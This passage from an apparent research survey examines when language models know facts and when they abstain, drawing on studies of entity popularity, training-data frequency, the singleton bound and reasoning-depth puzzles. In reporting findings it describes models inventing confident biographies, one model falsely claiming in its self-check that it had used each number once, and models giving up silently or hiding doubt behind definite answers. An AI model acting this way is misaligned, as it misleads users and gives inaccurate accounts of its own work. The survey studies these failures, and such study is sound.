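A separate test suggests that abstention may not always fall steadily as popularity rises. Bang and colleagues asked models about invented businesses and events in real cities and countries, and sorted the places into three groups by how often their names appear in books. The models most often treated the inventions as real when the place was moderately common. The researchers suggest that a model can detect that it has little information about a rare place, and has enough about a famous one to identify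 an invention, but is uncertain about places in between.

With only three groups, the pattern depends entirely on the middle one, but it fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that a signal for familiar names suppresses abstention. If the same dip occurs with real questions, a logistic curve would miss it, because such a curve can only rise or only fall.

### An explicit invitation to say "unknown"

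In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities. The prompt identified each entity by a short description, such as a role and an employer, and explicitly told the model to abstain by responding "unknown" if it did not recognize the name. Another model then judged whether the reply contained a specific, correct fact that was neither guessable nor already in the description.

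An entity's NameRank is the share of the 36 models that passed. Well-known machine-learning methods averaged 0.92, working researchers 0.40 and gold medalists of the International Mathematical Olympiad 0.12. Li and Shi included invented entities to see what score guessing would produce. Invented people and tools scored about 0.01, and invented papers 0.06, because a descriptive title reveals some of the content.

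This low floor shows that the judge rarely gave credit for invented biographies. It does not show that the models abstained, because an invented biography and the answer "unknown" both score zero. Some models often abstained when they did not recognize a name, while others always produced a confident-looking biography despite the explicit invitation to abstain.

In the published counts, the models attempted a description in 128,349 replies, and about a third of these, 43,831, contained no fact that earned credit. Testing 36 models on 4,685 entities should produce 168,660 replies, which leaves roughly 40,000 abstentions. When a model showed no knowledge of an entity, it therefore abstained slightly less than half the time. The other failures included both vague and false replies.

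Li and Shi also report recognition and abstention for 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, sorted into ten groups by how many views each event's Wikipedia article received in its first year. The table here shows five of the groups, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Typical page views in the first year | Recognized | Abstained | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,415 | 61% | 12% | 27% |
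| 16,514 | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| 67,583 | 77% | 6% | 17% |
| 251,374 | 83% | 4% | 13% |
| 3,312,033 | 95% | 1% | 4% |

Abstention rose as events became more obscure, but unsupported replies were more common at every level of obscurity. The average abstention rate stayed far below 50% across a range of more than three decades. Individual models could still switch abruptly from answering to abstaining. If four of the 36 models always abstained on the most obscure events and the others never did, the average for those events would also be close to 12%.

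### Can models tell what they know?

Li and Shi also asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which entity they knew more about in each of 3,350 pairs. The models could also answer that they knew both equally well or recognized neither. Li and Shi used the answers to rank the entities for each model, much as chess ratings rank players from game results.

The three rankings correlated with one another at about 0.90. But among the entities a model knew, its ranking was almost uncorrelated with how well it had described them. Li and Shi conclude that the models report how famous a name is in general rather than what they themselves know. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar comparisons but asks OLMo directly which entity is more popular. If Li and Shi are right, models give much the same answer to both questions.

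Other results from the same test are more favorable to the models. When a model had recognized only one entity of a pair, it chose that entity in 63% to 74% of cases and the other in 9% to 14%. In most of the remaining cases, it declined to choose. The recognized entity is usually the more famous one, so fame alone could explain this preference. But in pairs where the unrecognized entity was more famous, the models chose it in at most 9% of cases and declined to choose in 35% to 64%.

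A model that chose by fame alone would have chosen the famous name. The exact rates are uncertain because each model had only 14 to 69 such pairs. The lack of correlation among known entities is not strong evidence either, because Li and Shi had one reply per entity and some reference texts were harder to match than others. The models chose an invented entity over a known one in only one of 684 pairs. They seem better at telling known names from unknown ones than at judging how much they know about each.

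### When popularity makes little difference

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list every fact they knew about an entity, or to return an empty list if they did not know the entity. Giordano and Razniewski split the entities into three groups by their number of Wikidata statements and tested 200 from each. Precision is the share of the listed facts that Wikipedia and other web pages supported. Recall is the share of the facts in those sources that the model listed.

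| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 9% | 9% | 9% |

DeepSeek V3.2 listed a larger share of the known facts about popular entities than about less popular ones, and it made fewer unsupported claims about the popular ones. Llama 4 Scout's results hardly changed with popularity, but this does not show that it can recall as much about obscure entities as about famous ones. Its recall was so low throughout that it had little room to fall, and 9% of the facts about a well-documented entity may be many more facts than 9% for an obscure one. Even the least popular group was not very obscure, since every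 entity had at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters.

Llama 4 Scout also rarely abstained when it should have. In a separate test with 100 invented entities, it listed "facts" about 91 of them, compared with 43 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22 for GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4's recall was higher for more popular subjects, but its precision was lower. The prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Precision was probably lower because the longer lists included more obscure details, which the model was less likely to get right.

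GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, and for at most 16 of 100 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes the model less likely to discuss people. If so, an abstention curve for birth years would include refusals not caused by a lack of knowledge.

### Famous entities have obscure facts

Popularity is measured for a whole entity, but a model may know some facts about that entity and not others. Bang and colleagues print one question about who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951 and another about what rank the film *Honeyland* received in a particular survey of critics. Each question came from a random section of an article, so even the easiest bin could include questions about minor details.

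The same fact can also get very different popularity scores depending on which entity the question is about. In the replies that Li and Shi collected, every description of Aman Sanger mentioned Cursor, a programming tool Sanger helped create, but no description of Cursor mentioned Sanger. The replies were limited to about 150 words, so the models may have left out a name they could have given. Still, a scale based on the subject's popularity would treat a question about who created Cursor as easier than one about what Sanger created.

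Mixing facts of different obscurity blurs the measured boundary. Suppose a model knows the birth year of everyone with more than 1,000 monthly page views, and the doctoral advisor of everyone with more than 100,000. Both boundaries are perfectly sharp. In a test with equal numbers of each kind of question, accuracy is 0% below 1,000 views, 50% between 1,000 and 100,000, and 100% above that. A logistic curve fitted to these results would place the boundary near 10,000 views, although the model knows no more about people just above that point than about people just below it.

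Pooling the relations also makes the gap between the boundaries misleading. Suppose this model abstains whenever a person has fewer than 1,000 views. That threshold is exactly right for birth years, but for advisors it is too low by a factor of 100, so the model gives a wrong answer to every advisor question about people with between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The pooled curves would show a gap of a factor of 10, which is wrong for both relations. Fitting each relation separately avoids this problem. Mallen and colleagues likewise chose a separate popularity cut-off for each relation.

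Even within a single relation, page views predict recognition better for some kinds of people than for others. Li and Shi found that page views correlated strongly with recognition among actors (0.83) and athletes (0.86), but barely among computer science faculty (0.11) and less-cited researchers (0.05). About two-thirds of their entities had no Wikipedia article, so page views could not be used to measure their popularity.

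Citations were not much better, explaining 22% of the variation in recognition among 603 researchers. Among researchers with similar citation counts, models recognized those at MIT and Berkeley more often than those at UC San Diego and UC Irvine. In earlier work on Incompressible Knowledge Probes, a benchmark with seven tiers of obscurity, Li found that common East Asian surnames roughly halved recognition. Such differences widen the fitted curves.

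Popularity remains useful for comparing models, because it gives every model the same scale and does not depend on any model's answers. A count tied more closely to the specific fact works better for locating a boundary. *LMEnt* (2025) counted the training passages that mention both the subject and the answer of a PopQA question. This count matched the models' performance more closely than the subject's page views did.

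## Difficulty measured by how often a fact appeared in training

Some developers publish the text their models trained on, so researchers can count how many documents or passages state a given fact. This count, the fact frequency, is a more direct measure than page views of a model's chance to learn the fact.

### How to count a fact

Software cannot reliably recognize every sentence that states a fact, so most researchers count how often the subject and the answer appear together. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this for two sets of factual questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For the question of which city Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found the names with entity linking software, which matches each name in a text to a database entry, so "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same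 person. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where Dante was born. Kandpal and colleagues checked one document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents had enough information to answer the question, another 27% had something relevant, and 40% were no help. A count of 30 documents may therefore include only about ten that state the fact. *From Data to Knowledge* requires both names to appear in the same sentence, which rules out many chance pairings but misses facts spread over several sentences.

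Searching for exact phrases is faster. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) used Infini-gram, a phrase index, to search Dolma, an open corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). But an exact search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the football team "the Bills" or "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also returns mentions of the city. *LMEnt* combined Wikipedia's hyperlinks, entity linking and software that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. It found more genuine mentions than phrase search for 66% to 80% of entities, depending on the type of phrase search. Adding nicknames to the phrase search made it worse. In the least precise version, only 27% of the retrieved passages were about the right entity.

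Even an exact count of a fact's mentions would measure learning imperfectly. A hundred copies of one web page count as a hundred documents, but Zucchet and colleagues stress that a model needs varied wording to learn a fact rather than memorize a sentence. Developers may also train on the same text several times, which increases a model's exposure without changing the count. A model can sometimes infer a fact that no document states. For example, if a text says that a composer died in 1931 at the age of 60, the birth year must be 1870 or 1871.

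### Accuracy rises with the count

Kandpal and colleagues compared their counts with the accuracy of two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when roughly ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Each prompt began with four sample questions with answers. This format leads a model to answer every question, so the results are close to a curve of accuracy when models must always answer.

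The curve is very gradual. A logistic curve through those two points, with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, would put the knowledge boundary near 3,400 documents, and accuracy would rise from 10% to 90% over ten decades (factors of ten) in document count. A lower ceiling would make the curve steeper, and is more realistic because the scoring rejected any answer that did not exactly match an accepted one. But even with a ceiling of 70%, the rise from a tenth to nine-tenths of the ceiling would take about seven decades.

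To test whether questions about rare facts are harder for other reasons, Kandpal and colleagues gave them to human annotators who could read the relevant text. The annotators did best on the questions whose subject and answer appeared together in the fewest documents. Among questions with fewer than five such documents, the number of documents mentioning only the subject or only the answer did not predict the models' accuracy.

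To test whether these documents caused the higher accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on C4, a collection of web text. They sampled 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any sampled question, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many documents. The difference was small on questions that had few, because the first model had seldom answered them correctly either.

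The experiment shows that removing a question's documents lowers accuracy, although the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain a small part of the drop. It compared each question's full set of documents with none, so it does not show how accuracy changes with the number of documents. A finer test would delete half the documents for some questions and nine-tenths for others.

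Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their document counts in five collections of text and found similar rankings, with rank correlations between collections of 0.87 to 0.97. An open corpus can therefore give a reasonable ranking of questions for a model whose training text is secret, though not the number of times that model saw each fact.

Newer work has found the same pattern in other models. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined OLMo, a model with open training data, at six points during its training. The probability of recalling a fact rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, and this relationship appeared early in training. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that nanochat, another open model, was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on those with rare ones. *LMEnt*'s models, trained only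 on Wikipedia, answered up to 7.4% of PopQA's questions correctly overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together.

Frequency does not fully determine which facts a model gets right at a given point in training. *LMEnt* tested its largest model every 20,000 training steps and found that the model learned some facts that had appeared in only one to ten passages since the previous test, and forgot others that had appeared in more than a thousand. The form of the mentions may matter too. Among very frequent facts, the ones the model got right appeared in more passages that named both entities instead of using a pronoun or a description.

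### Confidence and abstention

A model's confidence in its answer predicts whether the answer is right better than counts of phrases in the training data do. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* using RedPajama, a family of open models trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. They counted how often short phrases from each question and answer occurred in the training text. On general-knowledge questions, the phrase counts for the question separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The probability the model gave to its own answer did better on every set of questions.

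Combining the two signals helped only a little on one set of trivia questions, where a small decision tree identified wrong answers with 78.1% accuracy, up from 77.3% with the model's probabilities alone. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, but the estimates varied widely between runs, and a simple cut-off on the model's probability had already reached 64.2%. The comparison is also a somewhat unfair test of fact frequency, because a phrase can be common even if the fact is rare. Zhang and colleagues found that very common phrases given as answers were often wrong.

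Researchers have rarely measured how abstention varies with the number of times a fact appears in training data. Much of the work with open training data uses models without post-training and prompts that leave little room for declining to answer. The closest attempt is *PhantomBench*, for which Jung and Gonen combined pieces of real terms and names into more than 60,000 invented ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those that never occur in Dolma, which puts them at zero on a frequency scale.

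Six small chat models differed widely in how often they failed to abstain. Gemma 3 12B did so in 73% of its replies, Mistral 7B in 34% and Llama 3.1 8B in 7%. The models failed to abstain 33% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but 16% when asked whether it existed.

Jung and Gonen also compared the invented concepts with real ones, and concluded that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in studies of abstention. But models that often abstained on invented concepts also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones, so some of their abstentions must come from a general reluctance to answer. The study has only three levels of frequency (common, rare and invented), too few to fit an abstention curve, and its counts cover mentions of a concept's name rather than of each fact about it.

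The missing experiment would count how many documents in an open corpus contain each fact, then run both the free and the forced pass on a chat model trained on that corpus. Both boundaries could then be stated as numbers of documents. The finished chat version of OLMo would be a natural choice.

### Facts with a frequency set by the experimenter

Using invented facts avoids the counting problem, because the experimenter decides how often each one appears. Zucchet and colleagues tested their models on new wordings of the invented biographies, so memorizing sentences was not enough. The models' performance plateaued before they began to learn about individuals. When the data included more people, each one appeared less often, and the plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

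Zucchet and colleagues traced the plateau to the attention layers, which had not yet learned to carry a person's name to the place where the model predicts the attribute. When they gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. The same patterns work for everybody, so seeing a few people often can help the model learn about the rest sooner. Making some people more common than others shortened the plateau, but the model then took longest to learn about the rarest people. The number of appearances needed to learn a fact therefore depends partly on how often the other facts appear.

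The models' confident errors about people absent from the training data also begin when the plateau ends. Until then, a model asked for such a person's birthdate gives each date a probability proportional to how common it is, which is the best possible prediction without knowing the person. Afterwards, its predictions for these people become worse than this baseline because it puts too much probability on particular wrong dates.

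### Abrupt thresholds

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and varied the share of biographies. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% or less of the text, but about 80% when they made up 40%. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on a smaller set of biographies, recalled almost none when the share was 25% or less and began to improve above 30%.

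More training did not remove the threshold. Gu and colleagues kept the share of biographies at 20% and trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. Accuracy depended on the share of the training text devoted to each fact, not the total number of exposures. The two rise together within a single corpus, but 3,000 exposures make up a smaller share of the text for a model trained on more of it.

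Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by competition for limited storage. Suppose a fact makes up a share f of the training text. Using one bit of storage for it lowers the average prediction error by an amount proportional to f. The same bit could instead improve the model's predictions of ordinary web text, but this benefit shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already captured the most useful patterns. An ideal learner stores the fact only if f is the larger benefit. If the error on web text falls as M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity, the threshold frequency is

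f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 people into 100 groups with different frequencies. For each model, they started with the most frequent group and worked down until accuracy fell below 80%. They measured an exponent of 1.15, compared with the 1.28 predicted from the error on web text.

Another experiment shows how abrupt the threshold can be. The 410-million-parameter model could not learn the full set of 1.28 million biographies at any share of the training data that the researchers could use without harming its other abilities. When they discarded enough biographies, each remaining person appeared more often and the model began to learn. Its accuracy was about 40% with 56.25% of the biographies, but near zero with 62.5%. Each person appeared only about 10% less often in the larger set, a difference of 0.05 decades.

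This knowledge boundary is sharp only for facts that are equally frequent and equally easy to learn, and real facts differ in both respects. Gu and colleagues expect a similar threshold for each individual fact, but warn that the transition may be less visible when a dataset mixes facts of varying difficulty. Errors in counting how often each fact appears would blur it further. Together these effects could turn many sharp thresholds into the gradual curve that Kandpal and colleagues found, although neither experiment tests this directly. Gu and colleagues also used unusual training text, much of which was biographies. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training data of OLMo 2, a recent open model.

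*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a different kind of threshold in models trained on natural text. A relation such as a country's largest city is "linear" if a single linear formula converts the model's internal representation of any country into that of its largest city. Relations became almost perfectly linear once their subjects and answers had appeared together often enough in the training data. Linearity had a correlation of 0.82 with these joint counts, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for the answer alone. This threshold concerns how a model encodes a whole relation, so it does not locate the boundary for individual facts.

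### The singleton bound

Errors about facts that never appeared in training also follow from a mathematical argument. Kalai and colleagues (2025) consider N training examples, each pairing a question, such as what a person's birthday is, with either the right answer or "I don't know". A singleton is a question that appears with its answer exactly once, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N.

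The singleton rate estimates how often a new example would concern an unseen birthday. If we shuffle the training examples, the last one shows a birthday that none of the others contain only if it is a singleton. Every example is equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is the singleton rate. The chance that one further example would show an unseen birthday is nearly the same. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

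If a birthday never appeared in training and follows no pattern, all 365 dates are equally likely, so any date the model gives has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

The last step relies on calibration. A base model, which has had only pretraining, learns to reproduce the distribution of its training text. If 20% of new examples would state birthdays that were not in the training text, a calibrated base model puts about 20% of its probability on statements of that kind. Nearly all of this probability goes to false statements, because the model cannot distinguish the true ones.

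Calibration here means only that the replies to which the model gives a probability above 1/364 make up the same share of its output as of the distribution that the training examples came from. The difference between the two shares is δ. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the shares differed, multiplying the probabilities of all these replies by the same factor and then rescaling the total to 100% would improve the model's predictions, so training would push the model in that direction.

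With E wrong answers possible for each question, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose 20 million of 100 million training examples about birthdays are singletons, a singleton rate of 20%. The second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points because there are 364 wrong dates, and the third subtracts 1.5. A perfectly calibrated base model must then make errors at least 18% of the time. With a million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term would subtract 11.8 points, and the lower bound would fall below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly tight. In the larger example, a calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20.1%.

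These percentages apply when questions are drawn as often as they occur in the training text, so someone mentioned a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as someone mentioned once. A test that asks about each person equally often would give more weight to obscure people, and its error rate could be much higher.

The unavoidable errors concern birthdays the model never saw, not those it saw once. A model with a perfect memory could know every birthday it had seen once, so its knowledge boundary would lie between zero appearances and one. Real models can fall well short of this. The largest BLOOM model got only a quarter of the questions right when about ten documents were relevant.

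A model that answers correctly about every birthday it has seen and says "I don't know" about every other makes no errors. "I don't know" appears about 20 percentage points more often in its answers than in the training text, so its δ is about 20% and the bound drops to zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, although they argue that rewarding guesses in grading discourages abstention.

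### Assumptions, tests and objections

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no false statements, that each fact has only one wording, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. Birthdays fit this last assumption well, but birth years fit it less well because they are easier to guess.

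Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on an earlier version of the bound. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. At a singleton rate of 100%, the bound would have required perfectly calibrated models to make nearly 100% false statements, but it still holds because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. Small language models fine-tuned on invented biographies also made fewer errors when the singleton rate was lower.

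Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating some of the training examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40% without reducing accuracy on direct questions. But in two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. Miscalibration can therefore reduce errors, as the bound allows, but does not always. The models generated statements freely and could not abstain.

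Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that the original bound treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. In science, known patterns make some of them much more plausible than others. If a model generates unseen statements that each have a 50% chance of being true, it will produce, on average, one discovery for every falsehood. The researchers trained models on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, and found that training sets with more singletons led to more correct new results. In such fields, a high singleton rate indicates possible discoveries as well as errors.

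*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to the bound's use of calibration. If a model is 60% sure of an answer, it is most accurate when it gives that answer every time, not 60% of the time. Its confidence can therefore be calibrated even though its replies do not follow the same probabilities. A model could also correctly estimate that it has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a stranger's birthday, and decline to answer. Its confidence would match its accuracy, but its δ would be large because it declines more often than its training text does. The bound therefore limits models that imitate their training text, but not models that use accurate estimates of their chance of being right to decide when to answer.

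## Difficulty measured by the number of reasoning steps

A question can be hard even for a model that knows every fact it needs. Suppose we ask for the birth year of the person who taught a certain composer's teacher. The model may answer each of the three linked questions correctly when we ask them separately, but make a mistake when combining them. Reasoning depth captures this kind of difficulty, unlike popularity and fact frequency, because it counts the dependent steps between the question and the answer.

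The number of reasoning steps also affects how a model can judge whether to abstain. An unfamiliar name in a question is an immediate warning sign, but a long calculation uses the same familiar operations as a short one, so the model has to predict that it will make a mistake or detect one it has made. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can do either, since it can still abstain after working through the problem.

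### How small errors multiply

In the simplest model, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and the model never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting all k steps right is then p^k. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate the depth at which accuracy falls to a given level s:

k = ln s / ln p

When per-step accuracy p is 0.9, overall accuracy first drops below one half at seven steps. With p = 0.95 this happens at 14 steps, and with p = 0.99 at 69. Halving the error per step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can take before its accuracy falls that low.

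Accuracy declines gradually as the number of steps grows. With p = 0.9, it is 90% at one step and 10% at about 22. For every value of p, accuracy falls to 10% at about 22 times as many steps (1.3 orders of magnitude) as it takes to fall to 90%.

Slight overconfidence about single steps can lead a model to answer questions with far more steps than it should. Suppose a model answers whenever it estimates that it has at least a 50% chance of being right. If it estimates its chance of getting each step right at 95% when the true figure is 90%, it will answer questions of up to 13 steps, although its accuracy at 13 steps is only 25%. With the correct estimate, it would answer questions of up to six steps.

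### Why the steps are not independent

Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the knowledge and the plan, so the model could fail only in executing the plan.

All but the smallest models had almost perfect accuracy on the first step. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model's accuracy started well above this level and then declined.

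Models became less accurate over many turns partly because of their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were just as susceptible, but models trained to reason in writing were not. Written reasoning also let models complete many more steps within a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without it, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

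Other work finds the simple model too pessimistic. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that models often correct themselves partway through a text, and that most of the risk comes from a few key words. The chance of success then depends mainly on the number of key words, which may grow much more slowly than the text. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) adds that errors are repetitive, and that accuracy declines mainly with the structure of a task, such as the number of facts to combine, rather than with its length in words. The value of p therefore differs between tasks and can change within one, so experimenters have to measure the accuracy curve rather than calculate it from the accuracy of a single step.

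### Puzzles of growing size

Puzzles can be made to require more reasoning steps without requiring more facts. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, including the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to list every move, and a simulator checked the lists.

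In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy fell slowly as disks were added, then collapsed to almost zero at around seven or eight disks. Beyond this point, the models gave lists of moves that broke the rules early on. Their written reasoning grew longer with the size of the puzzle until shortly before the collapse, then became shorter, although the models mostly had plenty of room left. This shortening was most pronounced in o3-mini and least pronounced in Claude.

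Shojaee and colleagues analyzed only replies in the requested format, which included a list of moves, so their experiment could easily have missed replies that admitted failure instead of listing moves.

The collapse looks abrupt partly because accuracy is plotted against the number of disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so in the simple model it squares the accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the puzzles with eight disks. Squaring that gives about 3% for nine disks, where DeepSeek-R1 did collapse. The decline would look much more gradual if plotted against the number of moves.

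Other results don't fit a constant p. Claude made more than 100 correct moves in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks, but fewer than 50 in one with twelve. It almost always solved the version that takes 31 moves, yet it failed at a River Crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that solutions to River Crossing are rarer in the training text. The number of steps can therefore rank puzzles of one kind by difficulty, but steps in different kinds of puzzle are not equally hard.

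### The dispute over the collapse

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, argues that the collapse came from the design of the test. Some models broke off their lists with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping this way is a refusal to write out the answer rather than an admission of being unable to find it. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though there were only a few trials. Lawsen also noticed that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The test scored every reply to these puzzles as a failure, including any that correctly called them impossible.

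In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the largest Hanoi puzzles. They answer that the first mistake with eight disks came after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before the models reached their output limit. Most models also failed the crossings from three pairs on, where a solution exists. Writing a program to solve the puzzle shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry out thousands of moves without a mistake. When Shojaee and colleagues gave models the method in the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

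Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found each side partly right. In the Tower of Hanoi, asking for only a few moves at a time removed the problem of length, but the model still failed from about eight disks. River Crossing did not get harder with more steps. The model solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four, but struggled most with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

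Newer models also have such limits. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain puzzle size. Among other errors, the models broke rules, ended solutions too early and gave confident wrong answers. Utsho and colleagues take the sudden drop as a sign that the models match patterns instead of following an algorithm. But they also give p^(2^n − 1) as the probability of solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks, where p is the probability of getting each move right. By this formula, accuracy would drop steeply even if a model followed the right algorithm and slipped only occasionally.

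### Giving up without saying so

Models might reason for less time past the limit because they detect that a puzzle is too hard. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret it this way because Gemini's effort per request also fell once the puzzles exceeded its ability. Even if a model does detect this, the user would see only a wrong solution.

Not every model shortens its reasoning as problems get harder. The small models in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) wrote longer replies with each increase in the difficulty of mathematics problems. One with 1.5 billion parameters failed to give a readable answer to 18% of the hardest problems. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared people with models on three kinds of reasoning problem. People tended to give up on hard problems where the models kept going.

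Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, counted open admissions of failure. They used Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, and raised the difficulty from three numbers to eight. Without special instructions, five open models almost never declined. Qwen3-8B got more than 65% of the eight-number puzzles wrong, so its accuracy had passed the knowledge boundary without any answer boundary in sight. (In a later test in the same paper, this model did decline 14% of the puzzles.)

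Depending on the level, 57% to 68% of the failures were plausible but faulty derivations. In one, the model used the number 6 twice, then checked its work and wrote that it had used each number only once. Most of the other failures were searches that never reached an answer.

Guan and colleagues then told the models to say when they could not solve a puzzle. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still never did. For Qwen3-32B, they sampled several replies per puzzle and classed a puzzle as beyond the model if at most half of the replies solved it. The model declined all such puzzles at the easiest level, where there must have been few. At the hardest level, it declined only about 30% of them, along with about 10% of the puzzles it could usually solve. Its overall abstention rate at that level was therefore at most about 30%, so it had no answer boundary there even with the new instruction.

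### Impossible tasks are a different test

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, such as how much of a drug to give a dog of unspecified weight. Training models to reason reduced the share of these questions they abstained on by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects of much of that training. Some models expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

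*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that the figure rests on two pairs of models. A newer paper, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), supports the direction of the effect. It compared six reasoning models with their ordinary chat versions. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones, while the chat versions were better at abstaining.

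Neither study measures the number of reasoning steps. Most of AbstentionBench's questions lack information, rest on a false premise or have no agreed answer. For its mathematics questions, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted the part of each problem that contains the numbers. Abstaining on these questions requires detecting that information is missing, which may take only one step. Recognizing that a complete problem needs more steps than the model can manage is a different task, and a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

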